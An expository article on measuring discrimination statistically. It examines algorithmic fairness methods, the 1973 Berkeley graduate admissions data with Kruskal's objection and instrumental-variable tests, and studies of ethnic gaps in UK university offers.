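The methods worked less well on the Dutch data. Žliobaitė and colleagues attribute this to the weak correlation between sex and the other attributes, since they designed the methods for cases where redlining is strong. A weak correlation might make the repair unnecessary, but it doesn't really explain why the repair would fail. The 2011 paper nevertheless states that the methods remove "exactly" the bad discrimination. The abstract of the journal version, *Quantifying explainable discrimination and removing illegal discrimination in automated decision making* (2013), says "almost exclusively", which fits the results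 better.

The census tests show only that a model trained on repaired data scores well on the measure that guided the repair, because nobody knows how much of the income gap in these data is due to discrimination. The true share is known only in the simulations, where the bias follows the assumed model exactly.

### Somebody has to nominate the variable

The split can be computed for any attribute, sensible or not, so Žliobaitė and colleagues leave the choice of explanatory attribute to the law or to experts. On the Adult data, marital status and relationship each explain a large share of the income gap between women and men, so treating either as explanatory makes much of the apparent discrimination disappear.

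They also measured how much information each attribute gives about sex and about income. The stronger these relationships were, the larger the explained share. So the fact that a variable explains a gap is no evidence that the variable is legitimate. A copy of the protected attribute would explain the most. For example, if the biased university used applicants' titles, Mr or Ms, in place of programme, each title would have an admission rate for only one sex, so there would be no midpoint to take. With the only rates available, the explained part would be (1 − 0) × 41 + (0 − 1) × 19 = 22 points, which is the whole gap.

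Marital status is a less absurd justification than that, but still a strange one. Kamiran and Žliobaitė list it with gender as an example of a discriminatory factor, but then, like the original paper, include it among the attributes they test as explanations. The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, as Mancuhan and Clifton summarise it, forbids lenders to discriminate on grounds of marital status. Žliobaitė and colleagues were trying every attribute and did not endorse this one. However, the global methods overshoot most with marital status and relationship, and these are the cases in which Žliobaitė and colleagues call special techniques "essential". The problem is smaller with working hours, which are a much better justification for a difference in income.

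### The past bias must be direct

Žliobaitė and colleagues also assume that any bad discrimination in the past decisions was direct. A trained model may introduce redlining, but the historical data must not already contain it.

Their opening example breaks this rule. A large consultancy firm rejected job candidates with criminal records, which were correlated with race. By their account, the firm did not intend to discriminate, but the court found the practice discriminatory because it considered convictions irrelevant to the screening. If the measure were applied to that firm with criminal record as the legitimate variable, and the firm treated Black and white candidates with the same record alike, the entire gap would count as explained.

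The same applies to a university that keeps medicine small because women apply to it. Medicine's low acceptance rate is included in the reference rate, so the 12 points of the gap that it produces count as explained. Whoever nominates programme choice as an explanatory variable is therefore solely responsible for justifying both the variable and the way the university has used it.

### Several legitimate variables at once

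Admissions rarely depend on one thing, so a university might want to take account of programme, grades and school subjects together. One way to do this is to form a group for every combination of values and treat the groups as the values of a single new variable. Žliobaitė and colleagues point out that this soon fails as variables are added, because hardly any two people share a combination. When everybody is unique, there is nobody to compare them with, and the calculated discrimination is zero.

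They suggest forming larger groups of similar people instead, and illustrate this on the Adult data with k-means clustering, which sorts records into a chosen number of groups around central points. They tried between 5 and 16 groups. The global methods again overshot, while the local ones removed the unexplained gap and kept reasonable accuracy.

When forming the groups, they left out sex, income, and the attributes "exceptionally highly correlated" with sex, so that sex would not shape the groups indirectly. They counted relationship, marital status and occupation among these correlated attributes, although earlier in the same paper they list occupation as only weakly related to sex. Because occupation was left out, it can explain a difference in income only as far as the remaining attributes happen to reflect it.

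Mancuhan and Clifton object that clustering is unstable, because each run on the same data can produce different groups and so a different analysis of discrimination. This is a serious problem for evidence that might be used in court. Žliobaitė and colleagues tried different numbers of groups, but this only partly answers the objection, since two runs with the same number can also disagree. Fixing the starting points would make the result repeatable, but it would not make that grouping more correct than another.

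Clustering also weakens the safeguard the method relies on. A judge can decide whether working hours are a fair reason for a difference in pay, but it is much harder to decide whether belonging to cluster 7 of 12 is a fair reason.

Žliobaitė's survey also describes grouping people by propensity score, here the estimated chance that someone belongs to the protected group, given their other characteristics. Researchers have split these scores into five ranges and compared outcomes within each. If programme is the only characteristic used at the invented university, the resulting groups are the two programmes, because 80% of applicants to medicine are women, compared with 20% of applicants to computer science. With more characteristics, people with quite different qualifications can end up in the same range because they are equally likely to be women. Žliobaitė warns that the results may vary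 with the analyst's settings and asks researchers to justify how they allocate people to groups.

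## Berkeley 1973: sex and choice of department

The closest real case to the invented university is graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, for autumn 1973. Berkeley received 12,763 complete applications to 101 departments and interdepartmental programmes. It admitted about 44% of the 8,442 men and about 35% of the 4,321 women. Eugene Hammel, an anthropologist and associate dean of the Graduate Division, began an investigation. The statistician Peter Bickel advised him, and J. W. O'Connell did the programming. Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell (1975) published the results in *Science* as *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions*.

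They distinguished "bias" from "discrimination", which people often use interchangeably. By "bias" they meant a statistical association between applicants' sex and the decisions that was too strong to attribute to chance. By "discrimination" they meant letting an applicant's sex influence a decision when sex has no bearing on qualifications. They treated a finding of bias as a reason to look for discrimination.

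### From the campus total to single departments

If women and men had had the same chance of admission, about 1,771 women would have been admitted. Only 1,494 were, and a shortfall of 277 is far too large to be due to chance. But Bickel and colleagues stated two assumptions behind this calculation. The first is that the women and men who apply within each discipline are equally well qualified. The second is that the distribution of women and men across departments has no important connection with anything else that affects admission.

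Since departments made most of the decisions, the next step was to find the departments responsible. Sixteen of the 101 either had no women applicants or rejected nobody, which left 85. Four of these accepted significantly fewer women than expected (at the usual 5% level), with a combined shortfall of 26 women. Six accepted significantly fewer men than expected, with a combined shortfall of 64 men. The overall shortfall of 277 women had almost disappeared once admissions were examined by department.

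The mistaken assumption was about how men and women were distributed across departments. Women made up almost two-thirds of the applicants to English and 2% of the applicants to mechanical engineering. Departments with many women applicants also tended to reject a larger share of both men and women. Weighted by number of applicants, the correlation between a department's acceptance rate and the share of men among its applicants was 0.56. Among the 17 largest departments, which received two-thirds of the applications, it was 0.65.

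Testing departments one at a time has its own problems. The department with the strongest bias against women had a result that chance alone would produce 69 times in 100,000. That sounds damning, but the investigators hadn't picked this department at random. They had looked at 85 and singled out the worst. The probability that at least one of 85 fair departments would look that bad is

1 − (1 − 0.00069)^85 ≈ 0.057,

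or about one in 18. The same correction leaves the department most biased against men at about 0.002, which is still hard to attribute to chance. Small departments are a further difficulty. If only a handful of women apply, the figures can't distinguish a fair department from a grossly unfair one.

### Pooling the departments properly

Bickel and colleagues still wanted one answer for the whole campus, because Berkeley had common admission rules and had to account for itself as an institution. They therefore worked out how many women each department would have accepted at its own overall rate, and added up the results:

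expected number of women = Σ wᵢ × pᵢ.

Here wᵢ is the number of women who applied to department i, and pᵢ is that department's pooled acceptance rate. The sum was 1,433, but the 96 departments in this calculation actually accepted 1,493 women. That is 60 more than expected, and chance would produce a difference that large, in either direction, about three times in a thousand.

This is a net figure, so opposite biases can cancel out, as they can in the unexplained part of a gap. Bickel and colleagues pointed this out and made two further checks. In the four previous years, the number of women accepted differed from the expected number by +24, −4, +25 and +7, all of which could easily be chance. They also followed 94 departments over five years. Two stood out for accepting too few women, by 16 and 40, and two for accepting too few men, by 50 in total. One of the shortfalls of women probably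 came from a drive to recruit minority students, most of whom turned out to be men. The committees that favoured women mostly seemed to be making up for long-standing shortages.

They concluded that the campus as a whole had not discriminated against women, although individual cases of discrimination remained possible. They also noted that federal agencies might have felt justified by the naive campus-wide calculation in withholding research money, which supported women students too.

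The 1975 paper found significant differences in ten departments, four against women and six against men, and a significant surplus of women in the pooled figures. Some later accounts oversimplify these results. Pearl and Mackenzie (2018), in *The Book of Why*, write that department after department favoured women. Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data*, describe the 1975 paper as finding no significant differences within departments.

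### Why women applied to crowded fields

At Berkeley, graduate programmes that required more undergraduate mathematics tended to be easier to enter. Across 83 programmes, the correlation between the acceptance rate and the amount of mathematics required was 0.38. Bickel and colleagues suggested that people without the mathematics for other fields had to apply to the humanities and social sciences, which increased competition there. They also suggested that students in those fields took longer to finish, so fewer places came free each year.

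Bickel and colleagues therefore traced the gap to earlier stages of education. They wrote that women are "shunted by their socialization and education" towards fields that are more crowded and less well funded, and that often lead to poorer jobs. Although they cleared the admissions committees, they still saw a problem, and they wanted universities to use their influence to equalise the preparation of girls and boys at school. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) likewise argues that even if no committee was biased, one can still judge the outcome unfair because of what shaped the choice of department.

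### The six largest departments

Most later discussions use a smaller table, which covers the six largest departments and over a third of the applications. Freedman, Pisani and Purves (1998) print it in their textbook *Statistics*, with letters in place of the departments' names.

| Department | Men applied | Women applied | Men's rate | Women's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 825 | 108 | 62% | 82% |
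| B | 560 | 25 | 63% | 68% |
| C | 325 | 593 | 37% | 34% |
| D | 417 | 375 | 33% | 35% |
| E | 191 | 393 | 28% | 24% |
| F | 373 | 341 | 6% | 7% |
| Total | 2,691 | 1,835 | 45% | 30% |

Calculated from unrounded rates, the overall admission rate is 14.2 percentage points higher for men than for women. Just over half of the men but only 7% of the women applied to department A or B, which accepted nearly two-thirds of their applicants.

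The decomposition from the previous section, with the midpoint of the women's and men's rates as each department's reference rate, gives

14.2 points overall = 17.7 explained − 3.5 unexplained.

The explained part is larger than the whole gap. If each department had accepted women and men at the midpoint rate, men would have led by 17.7 points. Their actual lead was smaller because, on average, women did better than men within departments.

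That average comes almost entirely from department A, which contributes −3.7 points to the unexplained part. The other five departments together contribute about +0.2, because their differences nearly cancel. Women had the higher admission rate in B, D and F, and men had the higher rate in C and E.

The result also depends on the reference rate. At the men's rates, the unexplained part is almost zero. If departments had accepted women at the same rates as men, about as many women would have got in as actually did. At the women's rates, it is −7 points, because about 190 more men would have got in if departments had accepted them at those rates, 165 of them in department A. The two figures differ so much because department A, where the difference in rates was largest, had 825 male applicants and only 108 female applicants.

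Freedman and colleagues also use the table to calculate what the overall rates would be if women and men had applied to the departments in the same proportions. For each sex, they multiply the acceptance rate in each department by that department's total number of applicants (933 for A, for example), add up the results and divide by the total of 4,526 applicants. This gives 39% for men and 43% for women. Women lead by about four points here instead of 3.5 because this method gives A slightly more weight, 20.6% instead of 18.3%. Without A, the reweighted rate is 33% for both sexes.

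By all of these calculations, women had no general disadvantage in the six departments compared with men who applied to the same department. The calculations differ on whether women had an advantage and how large it was.

### Kruskal's objection

After the paper appeared, William Kruskal, a statistician at the University of Chicago, wrote to Bickel that the analysis did not clear Berkeley of discrimination. Kruskal imagined a university with two departments that each accept all men from within the state and all women from outside it, and reject everyone else. If nobody records where applicants live, the departments can look perfectly fair. Pearl and Mackenzie recount the exchange.

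The 1975 paper contains two joke departments that make it easy to see how. Machismatics accepts half of its 400 men and half of its 200 women. Social warfare accepts a third of its 150 men and a third of its 450 women. Kruskal's rule can produce exactly these figures:

| Department and sex | In-state applicants | Out-of-state applicants | Who gets in | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machismatics, men | 200 | 200 | the 200 in-state | 50% |
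| Machismatics, women | 100 | 100 | the 100 out-of-state | 50% |
| Social warfare, men | 50 | 100 | the 50 in-state | 33% |
| Social warfare, women | 300 | 150 | the 150 out-of-state | 33% |

Conditional parity holds in both departments, yet changing the applicant's sex on any one form would reverse the decision.

Here the departments seem fair until one also accounts for residence. Of the 1,200 applicants, 650 live in the state and 550 do not. If women and men each had that mix of residence within every department, the rule would accept 54% of men and 46% of women. According to Pearl and Mackenzie, women in Kruskal's own numbers were behind in the total, ahead after adjustment for department, and behind again after adjustment for both department and residence.

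Assuming that women and men are equally qualified doesn't fix the analysis. Living in another state doesn't necessarily make anyone a worse student, so all the applicants in this table could be equally qualified.

### Why holding department fixed causes trouble

In the table above, women are also more likely than men to live in the state, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of comparing people within departments. A less extreme example that does isolate it uses the original invented university, where computer science accepts 40% of each sex, and adds a hidden common cause, an unrecorded factor that influences both programme choice and admission.

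Suppose that factor is preparation in mathematics. Half of the 1,000 women and half of the 1,000 men are strong in it, so sex and mathematics are unrelated among all applicants. Men apply to computer science at the same rate in both groups, with 400 of the 500 strong men and 400 of the other 500 applying. Fewer women apply there, only 150 of the 500 strong women and 50 of the other 500. Medicine ignores mathematics when admitting students, but computer science prefers strong candidates.

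| Applicants to computer science | Applied | Got in | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men, strong in mathematics | 400 | 240 | 60% |
| Women, strong in mathematics | 150 | 72 | 48% |
| Other men | 400 | 80 | 20% |
| Other women | 50 | 8 | 16% |
| All men | 800 | 320 | 40% |
| All women | 200 | 80 | 40% |

At each level of preparation, the programme accepts women at a rate one-fifth lower than men's. The overall acceptance rates are still equal, because three-quarters of the women who applied are strong in mathematics and only half of the men are. A programme that treated the sexes alike would have accepted 50% of these women.

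The difference in preparation appears only among applicants to a single programme. Both sex and mathematics affect who applies to computer science, so among those applicants, women are more likely than men to be strong in mathematics. In causal diagrams, a variable with two causes is called a collider, and conditioning on it can create an association between causes that were previously unrelated. If no hidden variable influenced both programme choice and admission, conditioning on programme would not cause this problem.

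Pearl and Mackenzie describe the error as confusing two operations. Conditioning on department means comparing the men and women who chose it. Holding department constant means fixing which department people apply to, whatever they would have chosen, and then changing only the sex on the form. Only an experiment, such as sending out fake application forms, can do that directly. Kruskal doubted that anything less could show that a university does not discriminate. Pearl and Mackenzie are more optimistic. They argue that if the common cause is recorded, comparing people with the same department and the same value of that cause solves the problem. In the table above, this comparison would reveal the 12-point gap among strong applicants.

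Berkeley's investigators had no such record. They assumed that men and women were equally qualified within each discipline, citing enormous practical difficulties in testing this with grades or exam scores. But if mathematical preparation kept many women out of some fields, as they suggested, the women who applied anyway may have been unusually capable. The 108 women who applied to department A could have been much stronger than the 825 men, and we can't tell from the admission rates whether they were. If they were, their 20-point lead might be what fair treatment would produce, or even less than it. If they were no stronger, the lead is evidence that A favoured women.

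### Bickel's reply

Bickel replied to Kruskal that conditioning on a decision-making unit, such as a department, differs from conditioning on a criterion for the decision, such as state of residence. Pearl and Mackenzie think he was not very confident about this, and quote his remark: "I see a nonstatistical question here: What do we mean by bias?"

Bickel's distinction is useful for deciding whom to hold responsible. A history department can only choose among the people who apply to it, so any discrimination by the department should be looked for in its own figures. But the women and men who apply there aren't necessarily comparable just because the same committee judges them.

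The 1975 definitions partly answer his question about the meaning of bias. They treat bias as an association, so a department can be unbiased when one ignores residence and biased when one includes it. Kruskal's departments discriminate whichever table one uses, because discrimination concerns what would have happened to an applicant of the other sex.

### A test that allows for hidden common causes

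Bhadane and colleagues accept Kruskal's point and ask whether the Berkeley figures could still prove discrimination when an unknown factor may influence both department and admission. They assume that no hidden factor influences both an applicant's sex and the admission decision, and that the data are free of selection bias.

Their test comes from work on instrumental variables. An instrument is a variable that influences a treatment and affects the outcome only through that treatment. Researchers use instruments to estimate a treatment's effect when hidden factors influence both treatment and outcome. In the Berkeley case, department is the treatment and admission is the outcome. If sex affects admission only through the choice of department, sex is a valid instrument, and the data must satisfy a set of inequalities that Judea Pearl published in 1995.

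For any department, take the share of all men who applied there and got in. Add the share of all women who applied there and did not get in. The total cannot exceed 100%, and the same holds with the sexes swapped. If d is a department, + means acceptance and − means rejection, then

P(d, +|m) + P(d, −|f) ≤ 1 and P(d, +|f) + P(d, −|m) ≤ 1 for every d.

Bhadane and colleagues write this more compactly, with a for the decision and s for sex, as

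max over d of Σₐ maxₛ P(d, a|s) ≤ 1.

To see why it must hold, suppose the history department ignores sex in admissions. Some share q of people would get into history if they applied, and the remaining 1 − q would not. Because the hidden factors are unrelated to sex, q is the same for women and men. The men who applied to history and got in make up at most a share q of all men. The women who applied to history and were rejected make up at most a share 1 − q of all women. The two shares therefore add up to at most 1.

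Now suppose that 70% of all men apply to history and are accepted, while 70% of all women apply to history and are rejected. If sex had no direct effect on decisions, the men's results would imply that history would accept at least 70% of all people, and the women's results that it would reject at least 70%. These add up to 140%, and no hidden difference in residence or talent can reconcile them. Given the assumptions, a sum above 100% therefore proves that sex directly affected decisions.

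Bhadane and colleagues applied the test to the six largest departments. They drew a million sets of probabilities that were plausible given the data, and every set satisfied the inequalities. Changing their starting assumptions about the probabilities made no difference, and a conventional significance test led to the same result. They conclude that the fairness of Berkeley's decisions is "undecidable" from these data.

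### Why passing the test does not establish fairness

When the data satisfy the inequalities, some fair process could have produced them. Bhadane and colleagues prove this for two sexes, two outcomes and any finite number of departments. But an unfair process could often have produced the same data. For example, the computer science programme that discriminates at every level of preparation easily satisfies the inequalities. Of all men, 32% applied there and were admitted, and of all women, 12% applied there and were rejected. These add up to 44%, and the sum with the sexes swapped is 56%, both below the limit of 100%.

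At Berkeley, no pattern of admissions decisions could have changed the result of the test. Department C has the largest combined share of applicants, with 12% of the men and 32% of the women in the table. Even if C had accepted every man and rejected every woman, the sum would have been only 44%, and it would have been lower in the other departments. All six departments could have rejected every woman without violating the inequalities. The million successful draws therefore reflect how widely people spread their applications and are no evidence about how the committees behaved.

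A violation is possible only if the share of men who apply to some department and the share of women who apply to it add up to more than 100%. The test could therefore be informative at a university where most men and most women apply to the same programme, but it could hardly be informative at one with a hundred departments.

Bhadane and colleagues also tested records of 5,239 PhD students at a Dutch university, where 6.57% of men and 3.68% of women graduated with distinction. Unlike the gap at Berkeley, this one persisted among students in the same field. They conclude that the awards were unfair if one rules out hidden common causes, and that the question is again undecidable if one allows for them. This test also had almost no chance of finding a violation, because with so few distinctions the sum could exceed 100% only if more than 93% of the women or more than 96% of the men had been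 in a single field.

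## British universities: ethnicity and applications to competitive courses

In Britain, people apply for a particular course at a particular university, usually before they sit their final school exams, the A-levels. They can apply to up to five courses through a central service, UCAS. Each university sees the grades the applicant's teachers predict, and either rejects the applicant or makes an offer, which usually depends on achieving certain grades.

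Ethnic minority applicants to the most selective universities get fewer offers than white applicants with similar grades. In 2010 the politician David Lammy criticised Oxford and Cambridge for admitting so few Black students. Sally Mapstone, a pro-vice-chancellor of Oxford, replied that subject choice was "a major reason" for Black applicants' lower success rate. At Oxford, 44% of Black applicants had applied for the three most oversubscribed subjects, compared with 17% of white applicants. Cambridge, the Russell Group (an association of leading research universities) and the head of the government's Office for Fair Access soon gave similar explanations, often mentioning medicine and law.

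This is the same argument as in the Berkeley case, but British researchers also have applicants' grades, so they can try to control for both qualifications and course.

### Boliver's test of the explanation

*Exploring Ethnic Inequalities in Admission to Russell Group Universities* (Boliver, 2016) used a 10% random sample of British applicants for entry from 2010 to 2012. The sampled applicants sent 151,281 applications to the 20 universities that then made up the Russell Group.

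UCAS would not tell outside researchers which exact course people had applied to, only which of 23 broad subject areas it belonged to. Boliver therefore measured competitiveness by the share of applications rejected in each of 398 combinations of subject area and university.

She then compared two statistical models. The first held constant the applicants' A-level grades, whether they had taken each of eight subjects that the Russell Group favours, and other characteristics such as sex, age and type of school. The second also held competitiveness constant. The results are odds ratios, which divide a minority group's odds of an offer by white applicants' odds, so a ratio of 1 means no gap. The odds of an offer are the chance of getting one divided by the chance of rejection.

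| Group | Offer rate | Average rejection rate where they applied | Odds ratio without competitiveness | Odds ratio with competitiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 54.7% | 47.2% | 1 | 1 |
| Black African | 21.9% | 58.6% | 0.45 | 0.54 |
| Pakistani | 30.3% | 57.4% | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| Bangladeshi | 31.2% | 59.4% | 0.51 | 0.74 |
| Black Caribbean | 29.6% | 56.2% | 0.61 | 0.76 |
| Indian | 43.1% | 57.8% | 0.62 | 0.84 |
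| Chinese | 49.6% | 54.2% | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Mixed | 47.8% | 51.7% | 0.80 | 0.88 |

(The table leaves out the group "Other", whose ratio goes from 0.59 to 0.46 and then to 0.73 in the next model. The 0.46 may be a misprint.)

Minority applicants chose more competitive subject areas, which explains part of the gap in offers. On the logarithmic scale that these models use, competitiveness accounts for about 23% of the gap for Black African applicants and 64% for Indian applicants. The remaining odds ratio of 0.54 for Black African applicants means that when a white applicant has a 50% chance of an offer, a similar Black African applicant has a 35% chance.

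Those percentages probably understate the effect of course choice. Controlling for a strong predictor of offers, such as competitiveness, tends to push odds ratios away from 1, yet Boliver's ratios moved towards 1. Suppose two courses receive the same number and ethnic mix of applicants. One makes offers to 90% of white applicants and the other to 10%, and on both courses minority applicants have half the odds of white applicants. If we ignore the course, the overall offer rates are 50% for white applicants and 43.5% for minority applicants, an odds ratio of 0.77. If we hold the course fixed, the ratio is 0.5, even though course choice has nothing to do with the gap.

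Like the pooled rates discussed earlier, the competitiveness measure counts some unfair rejections as competition. A subject area can also have a high rejection rate because many weak candidates apply, in which case the rate is a poor guide to a strong candidate's chances there.

Boliver also found that the gap was wider where minorities made up a larger share of applicants. This held for most groups, but not for Black Caribbean applicants. Universities do not see applicants' declared ethnicity when deciding, but they do see names, schools and personal statements. Boliver suggested that some selectors might be rejecting minority applicants to keep the intake representative of the country, which would be unlawful.

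Another possible explanation is that minority applicants may be weaker on average where more of them apply. Boliver looked for a similar pattern among private school applicants and found that their advantage stayed the same however many of them applied. Grouping courses into broad subject areas could also produce the pattern, if minority applicants tend to choose the most competitive courses within the areas that attract most of them.

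### Studies with different answers

Philip Noden, Michael Shiner and Tariq Modood studied 50,000 candidates from the 2008 admissions cycle, across universities generally. The Nuffield Foundation (2014), which funded the work, reports that Pakistani candidates received seven fewer offers per 100 applications than equivalent white British candidates, and Bangladeshi and Black African candidates received five fewer. Chinese candidates did as well as white British candidates overall because of their high grades, but did worse once the researchers took grades into account.

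UCAS reached a different conclusion in its analyses of 2015 and 2017, which Banerjee, Boliver and Gorard (2019) summarise in *Evaluating the fairness of admissions to UK higher education*. After accounting for predicted grades and the specific course, UCAS found that each ethnic group's offer rate was within the expected margin of error.

Banerjee and colleagues consider neither side's evidence conclusive. UCAS included only 18-year-olds who were taking at least three A-levels and no other qualifications, and who wanted to start university immediately. This left out mature students, people who reapplied after getting their results, and people with vocational qualifications. Boliver's sample did include applicants with other qualifications.

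UCAS also combined all courses, and the average offer rate was 84%. Many courses accept nearly everyone, so there is little room for a gap between groups. Suppose a tenth of a group's applications go to selective courses, where its offer rate is 10 percentage points lower than it should be, and every other course treats the group fairly. Its overall offer rate is then only one point too low, so a national average could look fair even when the Russell Group's most popular courses do not. The problem may be greater now. *Record number of UK 18-year-olds receive university offers* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reports that universities made 100,000 more offers than in 2025 as they competed for domestic students.

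For several years nobody outside UCAS could settle the matter, because UCAS had stopped giving researchers data on individual applicants. UCAS resumed sharing these data shortly before Banerjee and colleagues were writing.

### Subject area or exact course

A gap in offer rates between ethnic groups can remain when we compare applicants within a broad subject area but disappear when we compare applicants to the same course. Suppose a law school makes offers to 60% of applicants to its standard degree and 20% of applicants to its degree with a year abroad, whatever their ethnicity.

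| Group | Standard degree | Degree with year abroad | Offers | Offer rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 800 applied | 200 applied | 520 | 52% |
| Minority | 40 applied | 60 applied | 36 | 36% |

If we know only that all 1,100 people applied for law at this university, the gap of 16 points is unexplained. Boliver's competitiveness variable couldn't reduce it, because everybody in the table would have the same value, but the exact course explains all of it. Figures for the whole subject area could also hide a real bias against minority applicants if most of them had chosen the degree that was easier to get into.

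Matching applicants on exact course and exact predicted grades leaves very few people to compare. Suppose five minority applicants with the same predictions apply to one course, and the university makes offers to half of similar white applicants. Even if it treats the five equally, it will make them two or fewer offers half the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap between offer rates of 50% and 40%, a researcher would need about 390 applicants from each group.

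Adding up the results from many courses, as Berkeley's investigators did with departments, gives larger numbers. But very small groups of applicants distort the total if each group's expected offer rate is calculated from the group itself. Suppose nine minority applicants and one white applicant have identical predicted grades, and three of the nine get offers, as does the white applicant. The pooled rate is 40%, so the expected number of offers for the nine is 3.6. Their shortfall is under 7 percentage points, although the two groups' offer rates differ by 67 points. If all ten applicants had belonged to the minority, the shortfall would have been zero however many offers the university made.

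### Grades and missing variables

Boliver used the A-level grades applicants achieved, whereas selectors usually see predicted grades. If teachers underestimate minority pupils, minority applicants look weaker to a university than their final results suggest, and Boliver's figures overstate the unfairness of the university's decision. An applicant who loses an offer because of a low prediction is still disadvantaged, but UCAS's figures leave out this disadvantage because they use predicted grades.

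The evidence so far gives this explanation little support. HEFCE's *Higher education admissions* (2005), a study by the public body that then funded English universities, ran the same model with predicted and with achieved grades, and no ethnic group's result changed by more than about a percentage point. The applications dated from 1996–97, so the result could be different today. Among applicants to Cambridge for entry from 2012 to 2018, Black applicants were less likely than Asian, Mixed or white applicants to exceed their predicted grades.

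The variables missing from Boliver's analysis may matter more. Boliver had no results from GCSEs, the exams pupils usually take at 16, and could not tell whether applicants had the combination of A-levels that a course required. In 2013, Times Higher Education described an unpublished UCAS analysis that included both, along with predicted grades and the exact course. A "small" but statistically significant ethnic gap remained.

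Boliver goes too far in taking this as support for the view that oversubscribed courses do not explain most of the gap. If only a small gap remained, the variables together explained most of the original gap, and we can't tell from the summary how much of that was due to course choice.

### How a gap shrank as the model grew

HEFCE re-examined a paper by Shiner and Modood, who concluded in 2002 that "old" universities, those with university-level status before 1992, penalised most ethnic minorities, while newer universities did not. HEFCE used the same sample, 6,433 applicants with 36,102 applications, and changed the model one step at a time. The table gives white applicants' advantage at old universities in percentage points. A negative figure means the minority group had the advantage.

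| Group | Original model | Medicine removed | Variables added | Interactions added | All applications used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistani | 16 | 8 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Black African | 13 | 6 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Bangladeshi | 13 | 8 | 4 | 0 | −1 |
| Indian | 11 | 7 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Black Caribbean | 9 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Chinese | 3 | −2 | −3 | −4 | −4 |

The added variables included subject area, the average grades of each course's applicants, and whether people were retaking exams. The interactions let factors such as competitiveness have a different effect at old and new universities. Shiner and Modood had allowed this only for ethnicity and relative grades. HEFCE argued that their estimated effect of ethnicity therefore partly reflected other differences between the two types of university. The last step used all of each person's applications, whereas the original model had used one chosen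 at random.

Removing medicine from the analysis halved the Pakistani and Black African gaps. Minority applicants' choice of a very competitive subject could have created much of the gap, but so could worse treatment by medical schools. Chris McManus, who studied medical applications, had found that every minority group received fewer offers than expected.

HEFCE found no significant ethnic gap in medicine, but its sample contained only 572 medical applications from Indian applicants, compared with 10,910 in the records behind McManus's work. HEFCE acknowledged that it could not have expected to detect gaps of the size McManus found.

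Law was the exception to HEFCE's reassuring results. Old universities made offers for 31% of Bangladeshi applicants' law applications, compared with the 38% the model predicted for white applicants with the same characteristics. The corresponding figures were 40% and 47% for Pakistani applicants, and 38% and 44% for Black African applicants. At new universities, the shortfall for Black African applicants was 13 percentage points. Only Chinese applicants had no shortfall at either type of university.

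Everyone in these figures applied for law, so a preference for oversubscribed subjects can't explain them, though a preference for oversubscribed law courses might explain some of them. The model for law compared each person's grades with the average for the course's applicants, but it left out course-level variables such as that average itself. The comparison also depended on only 268 applications from white applicants. HEFCE thought the model might have produced the result but said nobody should assume so. It recommended an investigation of law admissions and asked UCAS to consider hiding applicants' names in the first stage.

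### Cambridge's analysis of its own applicants

In 2020 the University of Cambridge published an analysis of why Asian and Black applicants were less likely than others to enter it. The university ranked its courses by applicants per place for entry from 2016 to 2018 and divided them into five bands, each with about a fifth of all applicants.

| Group | Two least competitive bands | Middle band | Two most competitive bands | Most competitive band alone |
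|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 22% | 29% | 49% | 25% |
| Black | 21% | 40% | 38% | 23% |
| Mixed | 44% | 23% | 33% | 16% |
| Other | 25% | 33% | 42% | 19% |
| White | 49% | 17% | 34% | 15% |

Medicine and law, the usual examples of competitive courses, are both in the middle band. The most competitive band includes computer science, economics and architecture. However, applicants per place is an imperfect measure of competitiveness, since medicine may attract unusually strong candidates.

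Cambridge then gave more weight to people who entered courses with more applicants per place:

weighted entry rate = Σ (n<sub>c</sub> × k<sub>c</sub>) / (N × K).

Here n<sub>c</sub> is the number of the group's members who entered course c, and k<sub>c</sub> is the number of applicants per place on that course. N is the number of applicants from the group, and K is the number of applicants per place for the whole university. At the original invented university, medicine has 5 applicants per place, computer science 2.5, and the whole university 3.33. The weighted rate is 30% for both women and men, so the method correctly attributes the whole gap to programme choice.

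At Cambridge, the weighting closed the gap for Asian applicants. For Black applicants it reduced the gap only slightly, and A-level results mattered much more. Among people who achieved at least three A grades, Black applicants' entry rate was similar to the overall rate. For the group "Other", course choice explained none of the gap. Mapstone's explanation was about Black applicants to Oxford, but at Cambridge it fits Asian applicants much better than Black applicants.

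These figures are for entry rather than offers, so they also reflect who met the conditions of an offer and who turned one down. Cambridge looked at course competitiveness and grades in separate calculations, so it didn't compare applicants who were alike in both. Its "Asian" group combines Chinese and Bangladeshi applicants, whose offer rates differed by 18 percentage points in Boliver's data.

In the 2024 cycle, the University of Cambridge received 22,153 applications, 3.3% more than a year earlier. It now reports an average of about six applications per place.

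### Testing for different admission thresholds

All these studies compare offer rates among applicants with similar recorded characteristics. As at Berkeley, equal rates could hide unequal standards if one group is stronger on something missing from the data, such as references.

In *Are University Admissions Academically Fair?*, Bhattacharya, Kanaya and Stevens (2016) tried to test directly whether admissions are academically fair, meaning that the university sets the same threshold of expected academic performance for every group. They couldn't observe the threshold or everything the selectors knew, so they looked for decisions that a common threshold could not have produced.

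Their main assumption is that people who are clearly better on every recorded score also tend to be at least as strong in ways that the data don't show. This need not be true of each individual. Now suppose that men with a certain set of scores have at most a 50% chance of an offer, and women with lower scores on every measure have a chance above 50%. The reasoning then goes as follows:

1. The typical man with those scores does not clear the threshold for men.
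2. The typical woman with the lower scores does clear the threshold for women.
3. By assumption, the typical man is stronger than the typical woman here, on the recorded scores and overall.
4. The threshold for men must therefore be higher than the threshold for women.

Their actual tests used a slightly stronger version of the assumption, which makes the 50% line unnecessary. Any pair in which the applicant with better scores has the lower chance is then enough.

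The assumption could fail because someone who applies despite poor scores may have unusual strengths elsewhere, like the women who chose computer science in the example about mathematical preparation. To check, the economists treated the interview score as if it were hidden and found that people with better results in everything else also had higher predicted interview scores. This makes the assumption more plausible, though it can't prove that references follow the same pattern.

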